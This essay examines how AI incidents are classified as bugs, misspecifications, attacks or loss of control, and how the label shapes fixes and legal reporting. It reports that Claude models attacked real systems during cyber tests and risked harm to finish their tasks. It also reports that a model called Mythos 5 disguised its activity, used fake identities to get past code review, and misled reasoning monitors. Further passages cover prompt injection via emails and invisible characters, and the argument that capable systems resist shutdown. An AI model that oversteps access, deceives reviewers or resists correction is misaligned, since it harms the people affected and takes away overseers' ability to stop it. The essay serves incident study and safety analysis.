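Anthropic has investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

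After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded the models had been misaligned as well. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Anthropic found no single root cause in the models' training. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The new diagnosis of misalignment adds to the earlier one of misconfiguration. Anthropic still believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, and misalignment explains why they attacked them.

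These incidents also show that being able to stop a model helps little if nobody knows when to do it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. A Washington Post story listed in the AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had departed from a cybersecurity test that spring.

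The January incident also comes closest to a case in which the lack of a way to stop preceded the harm. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. If the model would have quit when given the chance, the lack of an exit helped to cause the harm. However, a control failure is defined by people being unable to stop a system, and in this case the model itself was unable to stop. The missing exit is easier to classify as a misspecification of the test. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

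### Three meanings of the term

| Meaning | What a coder should ask | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Poor human supervision | Could people have noticed and stopped the system, but failed to? | The crash in Tempe; AISI's monitoring |
| No working means of stopping | Did people who wanted to stop the system lack a working control or enough time? | Possibly Replit |
| A system acting against correction | Did the system do something that made it harder for people to notice, correct or stop its behaviour? | Partly in AISI's test |

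Only the lack of a working way to correct the system clearly matches the 2015 definition of loss of control. A system that resists correction causes a loss of control only if it succeeds, but a failed attempt would still be worth recording.

These kinds of loss of control can lead to one another or be mistaken for one another. Supervisors who ignore a system for long enough may notice a problem only when there is no time left to stop it. An agent that hides its activity can make competent supervisors look careless. Anyone classifying an incident therefore needs to know why nobody intervened, which a single box marked "loss of control" does not record.

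### When a system acts against correction

The case for treating control as a separate cause rests on this last meaning. Russell and colleagues make the argument in their article's section on long-term research. A system that chooses the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from continuing, including being switched off. The same reasoning applies to changes to its task or the way it makes decisions. They call systems that do not resist such changes "corrigible".

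The argument also applies when the task is well chosen, so fixing a misspecification can leave the control problem in place. If the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner corrected its specification so that it aimed for a clean floor, a sufficiently capable machine would still have a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it cannot clean while it is off.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology makes a related argument about an earlier Mythos model. It urges policymakers to look beyond the harm that a malicious person might request. They should also ask how a highly capable model is likely to behave if it has a hard task, can act partly on its own and works under limits that are not perfectly enforced. That description fits AISI's test well. On this view, loss of control starts with the model's conduct,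 before anyone tries to intervene.

The definitions allow resistance to correction to count as a misspecification, because the makers should have required the system to accept being switched off. But the same reasoning would turn many attacks into misspecifications, and the best reason for keeping attacks separate is that attackers adapt to repairs. A system that resists correction could also adapt. Unlike an ordinary misspecification, it might hide the evidence engineers need or find a way around their fix. Russell and colleagues also write of defending against attacks from "within" a system.

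The argument is sound in principle, but the incidents here only partly support it. After the public challenge, Mythos 5 disguised its activity. This counts as acting against correction because reviewers of the code could have stopped it. Mythos 5 disguised its activity to complete its task, as Russell and colleagues' argument predicts, and no desire for survival is needed to explain it. But it did not prevent AISI's staff from ending the run. In its four other incidents, Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

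A system can also obstruct correction without trying to. Anthropic tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its earlier incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Anthropic had to revise its own account of what its models believed, so coders would do better to record the obstruction than to guess at its purpose.

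### Control as a second dimension

The cases suggest asking separately what went wrong first and what happened when people tried, or should have tried, to stop it. One answer can change without the other. If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road, the software would still have had the same false assumption about pedestrians, but the woman would probably have survived. If the maintainer in AISI's test had been careless, Mythos 5 would have behaved the same way up to that point, but malicious code could have entered software that the public uses.

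UK AISI divided its own work along similar lines. One part improved the security and monitoring of its tests, and another investigated the model's alignment, which its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls "an additional dimension" of what happened. AISI maintains that a test environment must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". If an environment has to work even when the model fails, investigators need to be able to judge the environment and the model separately.

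| Incident | What went wrong first | What happened to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Misspecification | The operator could have intervened in time but did not |
| Replit, 2025 | Bug and misspecification | Unknown |
| AISI's test, 2026 | Misspecification, with a bug in some runs | The agent disguised its activity; a maintainer refused the code; staff noticed after days and then stopped the runs within about an hour |
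| Anthropic's four incidents | A misconfigured test and misaligned models | Mostly none during the runs, although one model stopped by itself |

With two columns, a coder doesn't have to decide which question to ask first, and can record both the false assumption behind a chatbot's wrong answer and the lack of time to intervene. The second column also records successes, such as the maintainer's refusal, which a list of failures leaves out.

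Causes are harder to separate from failures to stop an incident when a system resists correction, because the same conduct may be both. The fake identities in AISI's test were part of the attack and also a way to overcome the review that was supposed to stop it. A coder can easily record them as both. But justifying "loss of control" as a separate cause would require an incident in which the requirements and assumptions were otherwise right, the code had no relevant error, nobody attacked the system, and it resisted correction anyway. None of these incidents meets that description, since each had at least one other fault before control became an issue.

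## What does a wrong label do to the choice of a fix?

People classify incidents largely to decide what to repair. Engineers who blame a crash on an inattentive driver may install a louder alarm, while those who blame it on a false assumption about pedestrians will change the software. A wrong label can therefore lead to a wasted repair. The amount of waste depends on how specific the remedies are and whether the incident had one cause or several.

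### The usual remedies

| Category | Usual remedies | What remains if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Correct the system, then test it or prove it against the existing requirement | A wrong requirement, which the system now meets more reliably |
| Misspecification | Revise the requirement or stop relying on the false assumption | An error in the code, which may break the new requirement too |
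| Attack | Restrict access, harden the system and limit what it can do if someone deceives it | A fault that does the same harm without an attacker |
| Loss of control | Add a working override, earlier warnings and enough time to use them | The original fault, which people now have to catch every time |

Hoffmann argues that remedies for one mechanism of harm often do nothing for another. Security practices can reduce misuse and attacks, but they would not have given Starbucks workers predictable shifts. For harms like that one, she recommends assessing a system's likely effects before adopting it and consulting the people it will affect. Performance standards and testing can reduce an AI system's errors, but they don't stop a supervisor from approving whatever the system recommends.

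Even the right label does not guarantee a good fix. Hoffmann reports that explanations of a system's output, meant to help supervisors notice errors, have sometimes made the supervisors' biases worse. People who know more about AI may also distrust it too much and make less accurate decisions. Some attacks may have no effective patch, and patches may introduce new weaknesses. A defence against one attack often fails against similar ones, so she advises developers to assume that attackers will compromise some part of a system and to avoid basing essential decisions on a single input.

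The label matters less for stopping harm already under way than for preventing the next incident, because some remedies work whatever the cause. In the Arkansas home-care case, neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. A complaints procedure with human review, which Hoffmann recommends, could have restored people's care hours whether the fault was a bug or a misspecification. OpenAI's rollback of its flattering update would also have worked if the cause had been a coding error.

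### What a wrong label costs

An invented example gives a sense of the cost. All its figures are illustrative.

A company can afford one thorough repair after an incident. A repair that matches the cause prevents 60% of recurrences, and a mismatched one prevents 10%. If p is the probability that the company has the right label, the expected share of recurrences it prevents is:

0.60p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.50p

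If 70% of its labels are correct, it prevents 45% of recurrences. Each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy prevents another 5%.

The company could instead divide its effort between the two most likely categories. Each repair would be less thorough, so suppose the two together prevent 40% of recurrences if either category is right and 10% if neither is. If q is the probability that one of the two is right, the expected share of recurrences prevented is 0.10 + 0.30q, or 37% when q is 90%.

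Committing to one label is therefore better when 0.50p is greater than 0.30q, or when p is greater than 0.6q. If q is 90%, p must be above 54%. Assuming that one of the two labels is right, the company should commit only if it is more than 60% confident in the likelier one.

This matters most for bugs and misspecifications. A coder may be sure that an incident was one or the other but have to guess which. Then p is only half of q, and the company should divide its effort.

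The accuracy of real labels could be above or below the threshold. The two coders in the study by Jiao and colleagues chose different primary failures for about 27% of the incidents they both labelled. If each incident has one correct label, at most one coder can be right when they disagree, so their average accuracy was at most about 86%. It could have been much lower, because they may also have agreed on wrong labels.

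The result also depends on how much less effective the repairs become when they share a budget. If the divided effort prevented 50% of recurrences instead of 40% when either category was right, it would prevent 46% overall, slightly more than committing to a label that is 70% accurate. If the budget covers both repairs in full, the company can do both and prevent 55%. Correcting a sign error and rewording a requirement might take an afternoon each, whereas retraining a large model could use up the whole budget.

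The calculation so far treats every recurrence as equally harmful. Suppose an incident has a 70% chance of being a bug and a 30% chance of being an attack. If a repeated attack would do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a repeated bug, the company should repair the security weakness first, even though a bug is more likely. An attacker who can reuse a method against every customer might easily do that much extra harm.

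### Joint and separate causes

The example also assumes that each incident has one cause. When there are two, the harm done by a wrong label depends on whether both causes were necessary for the incident to happen.

The wrongful decisions in the British visa case apparently required two failures, because a test that the voice-recognition software wrongly flagged became invalid only if human reviewers agreed. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much and followed its verdicts too closely. Better software or better reviewers could have saved many honest test-takers from losing their visas, so the testing company could have misidentified the main cause and still made a useful fix.

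However, the cause left unfixed could contribute to a different incident later. If the company had replaced only the software, its reviewers might have accepted the next program's mistakes just as readily.

The invented ferry incident also shows that a repair can prevent an exact repeat without removing the underlying weakness. The fraudster's email succeeded because the agent obeyed it and the approval check skipped group bookings. Repairing either fault would stop the same fraud from happening again. But if the company repaired only the approval check, a fraudster with 60 bookings worth €190 each could stay below the €200 limit and still take €11,400. To prevent that, the company would have to change how the agent treats instructions in emails.

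Other incidents have separate causes, each enough to do harm on its own. Claude Code's answers got worse in 2026 partly because of a caching error, which was a bug, and partly because of a lower default reasoning level, which was a misspecification. If Anthropic had found the caching error and stopped looking, "bug" would have been a correct label, but users would still have had the lower default.

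Suppose both causes are always present, each repair has a 60% chance of removing its cause, and the two repairs succeed or fail independently.

| Causal structure | Recurrences prevented by repairing one cause | Recurrences prevented by repairing both |
|---|---|---|
| The incident needs both causes | 60% | 84% |
| Either cause is enough | 0% | 36% |

If both causes were necessary for the incident, fixing either would prevent a repeat, so it doesn't matter which one the company chooses as the primary label. If either cause was enough on its own, no single label, even an accurate one, will lead to an adequate repair, because the other cause would remain.

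Engineers can sometimes find out how two causes combined by replaying the incident with one or both removed. If removing either one prevents the harm, both were needed. If the harm stops only when they remove both, either was enough. xAI's experiments on Grok's instructions worked roughly like this. Someone with only a news report cannot run such a test and has to infer from the description how the causes combined.

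### Evidence from real labels and repairs

None of the studies discussed here compares how often incidents recurred after correct and incorrect labels, which would be direct evidence of a wrong label's effect. Some of them show how labels can mislead people or what organisations do after incidents.

In an older study of ordinary software, *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) manually examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, a change to the documentation or a reorganisation of the code. As a result, on average, 39% of the files that researchers would have marked as defective had never had a bug. A program trained on these records to predict where bugs will appear could send engineers to the wrong files.

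A feature request is roughly a complaint about the requirements, so some of these errors resemble confusing a misspecification with a bug. The study shows that such confusion was common even in projects with public code and records of every change. But it measured errors in the data used to predict bugs, not failed repairs, and it predates today's AI systems by about a decade.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, examined what people did after AI incidents. They started with 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the responses each article described. This produced usable responses from 6,893 articles. The model then assigned up to five labels to each article's responses, or 23,994 labels in total.

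That is about 3.5 labels per article, which suggests that organisations rarely rely on a single remedy. One news story about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids yielded nine statements about YouTube's response. Among other things, the company apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped running advertisements on 3.5 million videos and began using machine learning to find harmful content. Apart from the apology, which fixed nothing, these responses resemble dividing effort between several possible causes.

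About 40% of the labels were for kinds of response that Popchanovska and colleagues had added to an existing list. These include switching off a feature, legal action, compensation and "avoidance and denial", in which a company rejects responsibility. Many of these responses can be made without knowing what caused the incident. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after having to pay a customer US$482. Suspending a chatbot prevents it from repeating a mistake, whatever the cause.

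Despite its title, the study does not test what works. Its labels record that a response took place, or that a company announced one, not whether similar harm happened again. The study also counts articles instead of incidents, so a widely reported scandal contributes more labels. The researchers manually reviewed 300 classified texts and revised their instructions until they were satisfied, but they judged accuracy by their own agreement about each label.

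Jiao and colleagues trace a diagnosis to a remedy in more detail in the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. They classify the primary failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design. They point out that this problem could arise without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a test of individual messages could not have detected it. They recommend evaluating whole conversations, giving guardians some visibility and requiring the system to escalate signs of a crisis.

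A company that labelled this case a bug might look for a single message that its filter should have blocked. It could improve the filter and still miss the next dangerous relationship. If the company called the case a misspecification, it would be more likely to add a requirement for the whole conversation.

Jiao and colleagues' primary label for the school weapons detector case is unreliability, which suggests building a more accurate detector. But they consider the detector's error ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the procedure that sent armed police. They instead propose assessing, before a school installs such a system, what the school and the police will do when it is wrong. They could recommend this because they had also noted the lack of human confirmation. Someone with only the primary label would probably have chosen a less useful fix.

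### How vendors classify flaws

Companies that sell AI systems often have to label a flaw before it has harmed anyone. The label can determine which team investigates, how urgently, and whether the person who reported the flaw gets paid.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what an attacker can achieve with it. A flaw is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to "important". If the result is harmful content, such as hate speech, Microsoft assesses the problem separately and decides only whether to investigate, not how severe it is. The same method can therefore receive the highest severity rating or none.

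Microsoft also does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. Lambros and Wilson's comparison of security risks has a separate category for it. Someone who followed Microsoft's decisions would record fewer security failures than someone who used Lambros and Wilson's categories, even from the same reports.

Google's rules also distinguish the method of an attack from its result. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, but pays for attacks with results such as changing a victim's account or leaking sensitive information. Google said a bug bounty was not the right format for content problems and asked people to report these through its products instead, with details such as which model they had used.

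This makes some sense as a way to match reports to fixes. Engineers can often close a specific route to someone's account, but they may have to retrain a model to stop it from producing offensive answers, and one example may not help them much. Google also made a wrong label less likely to reduce the reward for reporting a flaw, because a single panel considers the reward tables for both security and abuse and pays the higher amount.

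In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty alongside its existing security bounty. The new program accepts some problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, and staff can move reports between the two programs. A report sent to the wrong program is therefore easy to redirect, if either program covers the problem.

Some problems fall outside both the usual security definition and the new safety bounty. The bounty generally excludes jailbreaks, but a private program that OpenAI (2026) described in July pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. OpenAI apparently gives more weight to the possible harm than to the name of the method.

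The safety bounty also accepts a third-party prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold helps staff reproduce reports, but it is a poor guide to risk. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### A flaw that Google declined to fix

In 2025, the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with "ASCII smuggling", which uses invisible characters to hide instructions in text. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, an attacker could put such instructions in an email, and Google's Gemini would read them when it summarized the message. Google called this social engineering, which means manipulating people, and declined to fix it.

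Under the 2015 definitions, using the method against someone would be an attack, because an outsider would intentionally manipulate Gemini without authorization. It would probably exploit a misspecification too, if Google had assumed that users could see all the text Gemini was reading. The label "social engineering" places the problem with the user, and the usual remedy is to teach people to recognize suspicious messages. That would help little here because the instructions are invisible.

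Protection against this method seems to have been possible, since BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail, as a security company, has an interest in people taking such flaws seriously, and its tests do not show that anyone was harmed. Google may have been right that an attacker would have to deceive a person to do damage.

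The OECD's monitor nevertheless included the case. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) describes a vulnerability that could lead to false identities, corrupted data and data breaches. Google, which could have fixed the flaw, treated it as outside the scope of a security repair, even though a public database listed it as a security problem.

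### Legal duties that depend on a label

In some places, an incident's label also determines whether a company has to report it to the government. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

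| Kind of incident | Closest category in the four-way split | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorization | Attack | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materializes | Any, depending on the cause | Some harm resulting from that risk |
| Developers or users lose control of a model | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury |
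| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Loss of control, if the deception succeeds | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The rule on deception does not cover deception in tests designed to elicit it.

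This list has no separate category for bugs or misspecifications. A developer has to report one only if it led to a listed kind of incident, so the boundaries of "loss of control" matter. The law's list of definitions does not include that term.

Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to control drug pumps. A rounding error doubles one patient's dose, and the patient dies before a nurse can stop the pump. This is a bug. It is also a loss of control in the 2015 sense, because nobody could intervene in time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a narrower sense, which excludes this case because the hospital can still switch off the system. A lawyer using the 2015 sense would advise the developer to report the death, but one using the narrower sense might not.

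If someone had caused the overdose with hidden text in the patient's notes, the incident could be called an attack, but the law's provision on weights would not apply because the attacker would have manipulated only the model's input. The duty to report would again probably depend on whether the incident counted as a loss of control.

The provision on deception is also narrower than it may sound. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, Anthropic, so that deception alone would probably not qualify. It is still worrying evidence about the model.

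New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts the same four kinds of incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version instead used harm thresholds, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people. The final definitions depend more on what the model or an intruder did, so a developer has to at least partly diagnose an incident to know whether it must report it.

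A developer may not have long to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it. The amended act published by the New York State Senate allows 72 hours after the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

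Anthropic revised its diagnosis of its own test incidents after a longer investigation, which shows how difficult these deadlines could be. Both laws let developers amend a report when they learn more, but a developer that wrongly decides it has an ordinary bug may never file one.

The reports may not reveal much about labels and repairs either. The laws require the forms to collect the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The forms do not have to cover the cause or the fix. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Outside researchers probably will not be able to use the reports to check whether a wrong label led to a recurrence.

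The European Union's AI Act depends less on diagnosing the cause. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its deadlines for reporting a serious incident vary with the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A company still has to establish that an AI system contributed, but it doesn't have to decide whether the cause was a bug, an attack or a loss of control. But a rule based on harm will usually miss deception that has not yet hurt anyone.

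## Would recording several factors work better than choosing one category?

In 1995, an American Airlines jet crashed on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to fly in via a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards the mountains. Leveson (2004), a safety engineer at MIT, lists seven explanations for that keystroke in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*. For example, the captain skipped the usual check with the other pilot, the printed chart used "R" for Rozo although the computer required the full name, and the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate names. Each explanation accounts for the event, so which one an investigator chooses may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

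*Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report on applying aviation's safety methods to computer security, observes that security professionals often look for the "one thing" that led to an incident. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call this habit "root cause seduction" and warn that people who give in to it fix symptoms and then have the same accident again. Giving an AI incident one primary label carries a similar risk, and researchers have proposed several ways to record more factors.

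### Factors grouped by type

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three types:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training and feedback data, its learning methods, its system prompt and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its inputs and tools.
- Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information the agent had.
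- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

These types contain 11 groups and 46 specific factors. An investigator treats each factor as a hypothesis and checks it against logs and design documents.

Ezell and colleagues find a factor of each type in EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The scaffolding blocked neither the malicious email nor the leak of confidential data. An attacker could place instructions where Copilot would read them. The model then either mistook them for the user's instructions or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Different people can act on different factors. For example, a developer can improve the filter, while a customer can keep the agent away from untrusted text.

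The framework is less suitable for counting attacks because it splits them across four factors: poisoned training data, poisoned feedback, vulnerable tools and malicious text. None of the 46 factors records whether a person could have stopped the agent.

### A review that ends with a repair

At hospital morbidity and mortality conferences, staff reconstruct what went wrong in a case without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for clinical AI. Reviewers would record the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the clinical pathway (how the risk affected care) and the corrective action.

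In one of the five test cases, a new patient asked for a refill of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, from a bottle labeled for daily use. The correct schedule is weekly, and taking the drug daily can kill. An AI model recommended refilling the prescription for daily use.

| Field | Entry for the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient's records gave no schedule, and the bottle gave a dangerous one |
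| Mechanism | The model accepted the bottle's instructions and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | A recommendation that could have poisoned the patient if her doctor had followed it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, review by a pharmacist and other safeguards |

Two clinicians agreed on all 20 entries for the five cases. However, both co-wrote the paper, and five cases are too few to show that other reviewers would agree. In every case, the corrective action was mostly extra checks around the model, even though the mechanisms had different names. Identifying the mechanism precisely may therefore not change the repair much.

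The corrective action field could be more valuable to researchers. If hospitals also recorded whether similar errors recurred, they would collect evidence about which fixes work for which diagnosed causes, which is missing for AI incidents in general.

### Faults with several dimensions

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, handle attacks more neatly. They describe every fault in a computer system by eight two-way choices:

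- whether it arose during development or use
- whether it was inside or outside the system
- whether nature or people caused it
- whether it affected hardware or software
- whether anyone meant harm
- whether the action behind it was deliberate
- whether it was an accident or came from incompetence
- whether it was permanent or temporary

Eight such choices allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Avižienis and colleagues consider only 31 of them likely, partly because some choices don't apply to some faults, such as whether a fault caused by a cosmic ray was intentional.

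In this scheme, an attack usually involves two faults: the attacker's action, which is external, malicious and happens during use, and the weakness it exploits, which is internal, usually not malicious, and often dates from development. A coder can record both without needing a rule for choosing between them.

Asking whether an action was deliberate also separates two kinds of fault that a four-way label might not. Some faults are mistakes that nobody knew they were making, such as the caching error in Claude Code. Others are decisions that turned out badly, such as Anthropic's choice of a lower default reasoning level. Avižienis and colleagues explain that deliberate faults generally come from trade-offs, and that people often recognize them as faults only after something has gone wrong.

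Some of the eight choices require evidence that news reports almost never contain. Avižienis and colleagues say that deciding whether incompetence was to blame may take a board of inquiry or a court. The scheme also doesn't fill the largest gap in the four-way split, because a malicious fault must disrupt a system, improperly change it or expose its secrets. Someone who makes a deepfake with a working tool does none of these.

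### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. An investigator can always add an earlier event, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator decides to stop. She instead treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines must keep a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and an accident means their control was inadequate.

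Investigators can apply this idea with a method called CAST. They identify the constraint that the accident violated and map everyone and everything that should have enforced it, from software to regulators. For each one, they ask what it did, what picture of the situation it acted on and what feedback it received.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the method with a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor, a safety system shut a gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The safety system had worked as designed. The operators had kept adding heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no training in restarts, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature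 was rising.

Everyone also believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. The explosion counts as a misspecification in the four-way split, because an assumption about the environment had become false. That label is correct, but it omits why Shell never rechecked the assumption. Leveson argues that fixing such organisational causes improves safety most, because they contribute to many different accidents.

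However, her approach can't replace the four categories in a database, because it treats every accident as a failure of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies her ideas to AI. They hold that somebody or something has lost control whenever a system with controls leaves its safe limits. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent would then have the same label as an agent that escapes its developer.

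It is also uncertain how well the approach suits AI. Barrett and colleagues examine only a simple arrangement, without multiple agents or self-modifying systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the methods need changes for systems whose developers specify behaviour through examples instead of written procedures.

The best evidence that a broader analysis finds more comes from a fertilizer plant. Leveson reports that two expert teams separately looked for hazards in the same design, without knowing about an incident that later occurred there. The team using an established method proposed 436 actions but missed a flaw that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team used STPA, a method for predicting accidents that rests on the same theory as CAST, and identified the causes with less than half the people and time. This is a single comparison, described by the person who developed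 the theory, and it involved predicting hazards, not classifying incidents.

### A scheme with three questions

A database could borrow from these approaches and keep the terms of the four-way split. Bugs and misspecifications are flaws, an attack is a trigger, and loss of control is a reason nobody stopped the harm. Because these are different kinds of fact about an incident, a coder can record more than one. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that whole taxonomies can coexist in one database because they cover different aspects of an incident.

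| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where did the flaw originate? | Bug; misspecification; both; no flaw found in the system; cannot tell |
| What triggered the harm? | Attack; misuse; ordinary use or an outside event; cannot tell |
| Why did nobody stop it in time? | They had no working control or too little time (loss of control); they could have stopped it but did not (poor supervision); the system acted against correction; somebody did stop it in time; cannot tell |

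Here is how three incidents from earlier sections would look. The single label for the Uber crash is the category closest to the official cause, which was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car.

| Incident | Single label | Origin of the flaw | Trigger | Why nobody stopped it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018 | Loss of control | Misspecification: the software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Outside event: a woman crossed there | Poor supervision: the operator had working brakes but was watching her phone |
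| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Attack | Misspecification: Microsoft had apparently assumed that users would teach Tay mostly harmless things | Attack: users manipulated it on purpose | Cannot tell: Microsoft switched Tay off within 24 hours, but it is unclear when staff noticed |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Bug, by xAI's account | Both: an update revived retired instructions, and their wording encouraged hateful replies | Ordinary use, or an attack if the users were unauthorized | Cannot tell: xAI did not explain why its tests missed the change |

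In all three incidents, the company had specified something badly, but none of the single labels is "misspecification". Someone who counted only the labels would see a problem with drivers, a problem with hostile users and a coding error. Three incidents that are hard to label can't show how often a single label leaves out a misspecification.

The extra columns also correct the Uber record, where the label "loss of control" wrongly suggests that the operator could not have stopped the car. Deepfakes fit the scheme too, because a coder can record "no flaw found in the system" and "misuse".

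### The case for one label

If 300 incidents have one label each, the four counts add up to 300, and readers can compare them with last year's. CSET's early classification allowed several labels per incident, so readers of its totals can only estimate how many incidents were counted more than once. The three-question scheme avoids most of this problem because "both" is a separate answer, so each column still adds up to 300.

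Broad labels may also last longer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the technology of a decade ago might now put most incidents under "other". Several of the 46 factors for AI agents refer to current technology, such as system prompts, and could become outdated in the same way, while "bug" and "attack" probably won't.

A single label can also get a report to the right team faster. A report labelled "attack" goes to the security team, but a report that lists three factors could go to three teams, and each might leave it to the others. Leveson describes an iron and steel plant where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to fix it. An organisation can reduce this risk by making one person responsible for each repair, as Mui and colleagues recommend.

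The argument that one label makes responsibility clear is weaker. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, notes that CAST deliberately avoids blame, while liability, insurance and regulation also require establishing who was responsible and for how much. But the label "attack" doesn't identify the attacker or show what share of the loss the operator should bear for leaving a weakness open. A court would want to know about both the trigger and the flaw. Assigning blame isn't a goal for a public database such as the AI Incident Database, where categories are meant to describe incidents without blaming the parties.

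### What the extra fields cost

Recording several factors would leave more answers blank. If human intervention is as poorly documented as the performance of safeguards is in the Agent Incident Registry, coders would have to answer "cannot tell" for about four out of five incidents when asked why nobody stopped the harm.

If coders could answer each of the three questions for 70% of incidents, and missing answers were independent, they could answer all three for only about 34% (0.70³). The real figure would probably be higher, because an incident with a poor record is likely to lack several answers at once, but it could not exceed 70%.

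A blank can still be useful because it shows that information is missing. Mui and colleagues treat missing logs as a possible weakness in how a hospital manages its AI, which may need its own repair. A single label can hide missing information, because a coder who knows only that there was an attacker can write "attack" without recording that the flaw is unknown.

Coders would also have more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of the three questions 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three for only about 51% of incidents.

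Coders would sometimes disagree about which question a fact belongs to. The update that revived Grok's old instructions could count as part of the flaw or as the event that triggered the harm. Avižienis and colleagues don't settle this, because they treat maintenance as a kind of development but class wrong settings as faults that arise in use. A codebook would need its own rule, for example that anything the developer or operator changed belongs to the question about origin.

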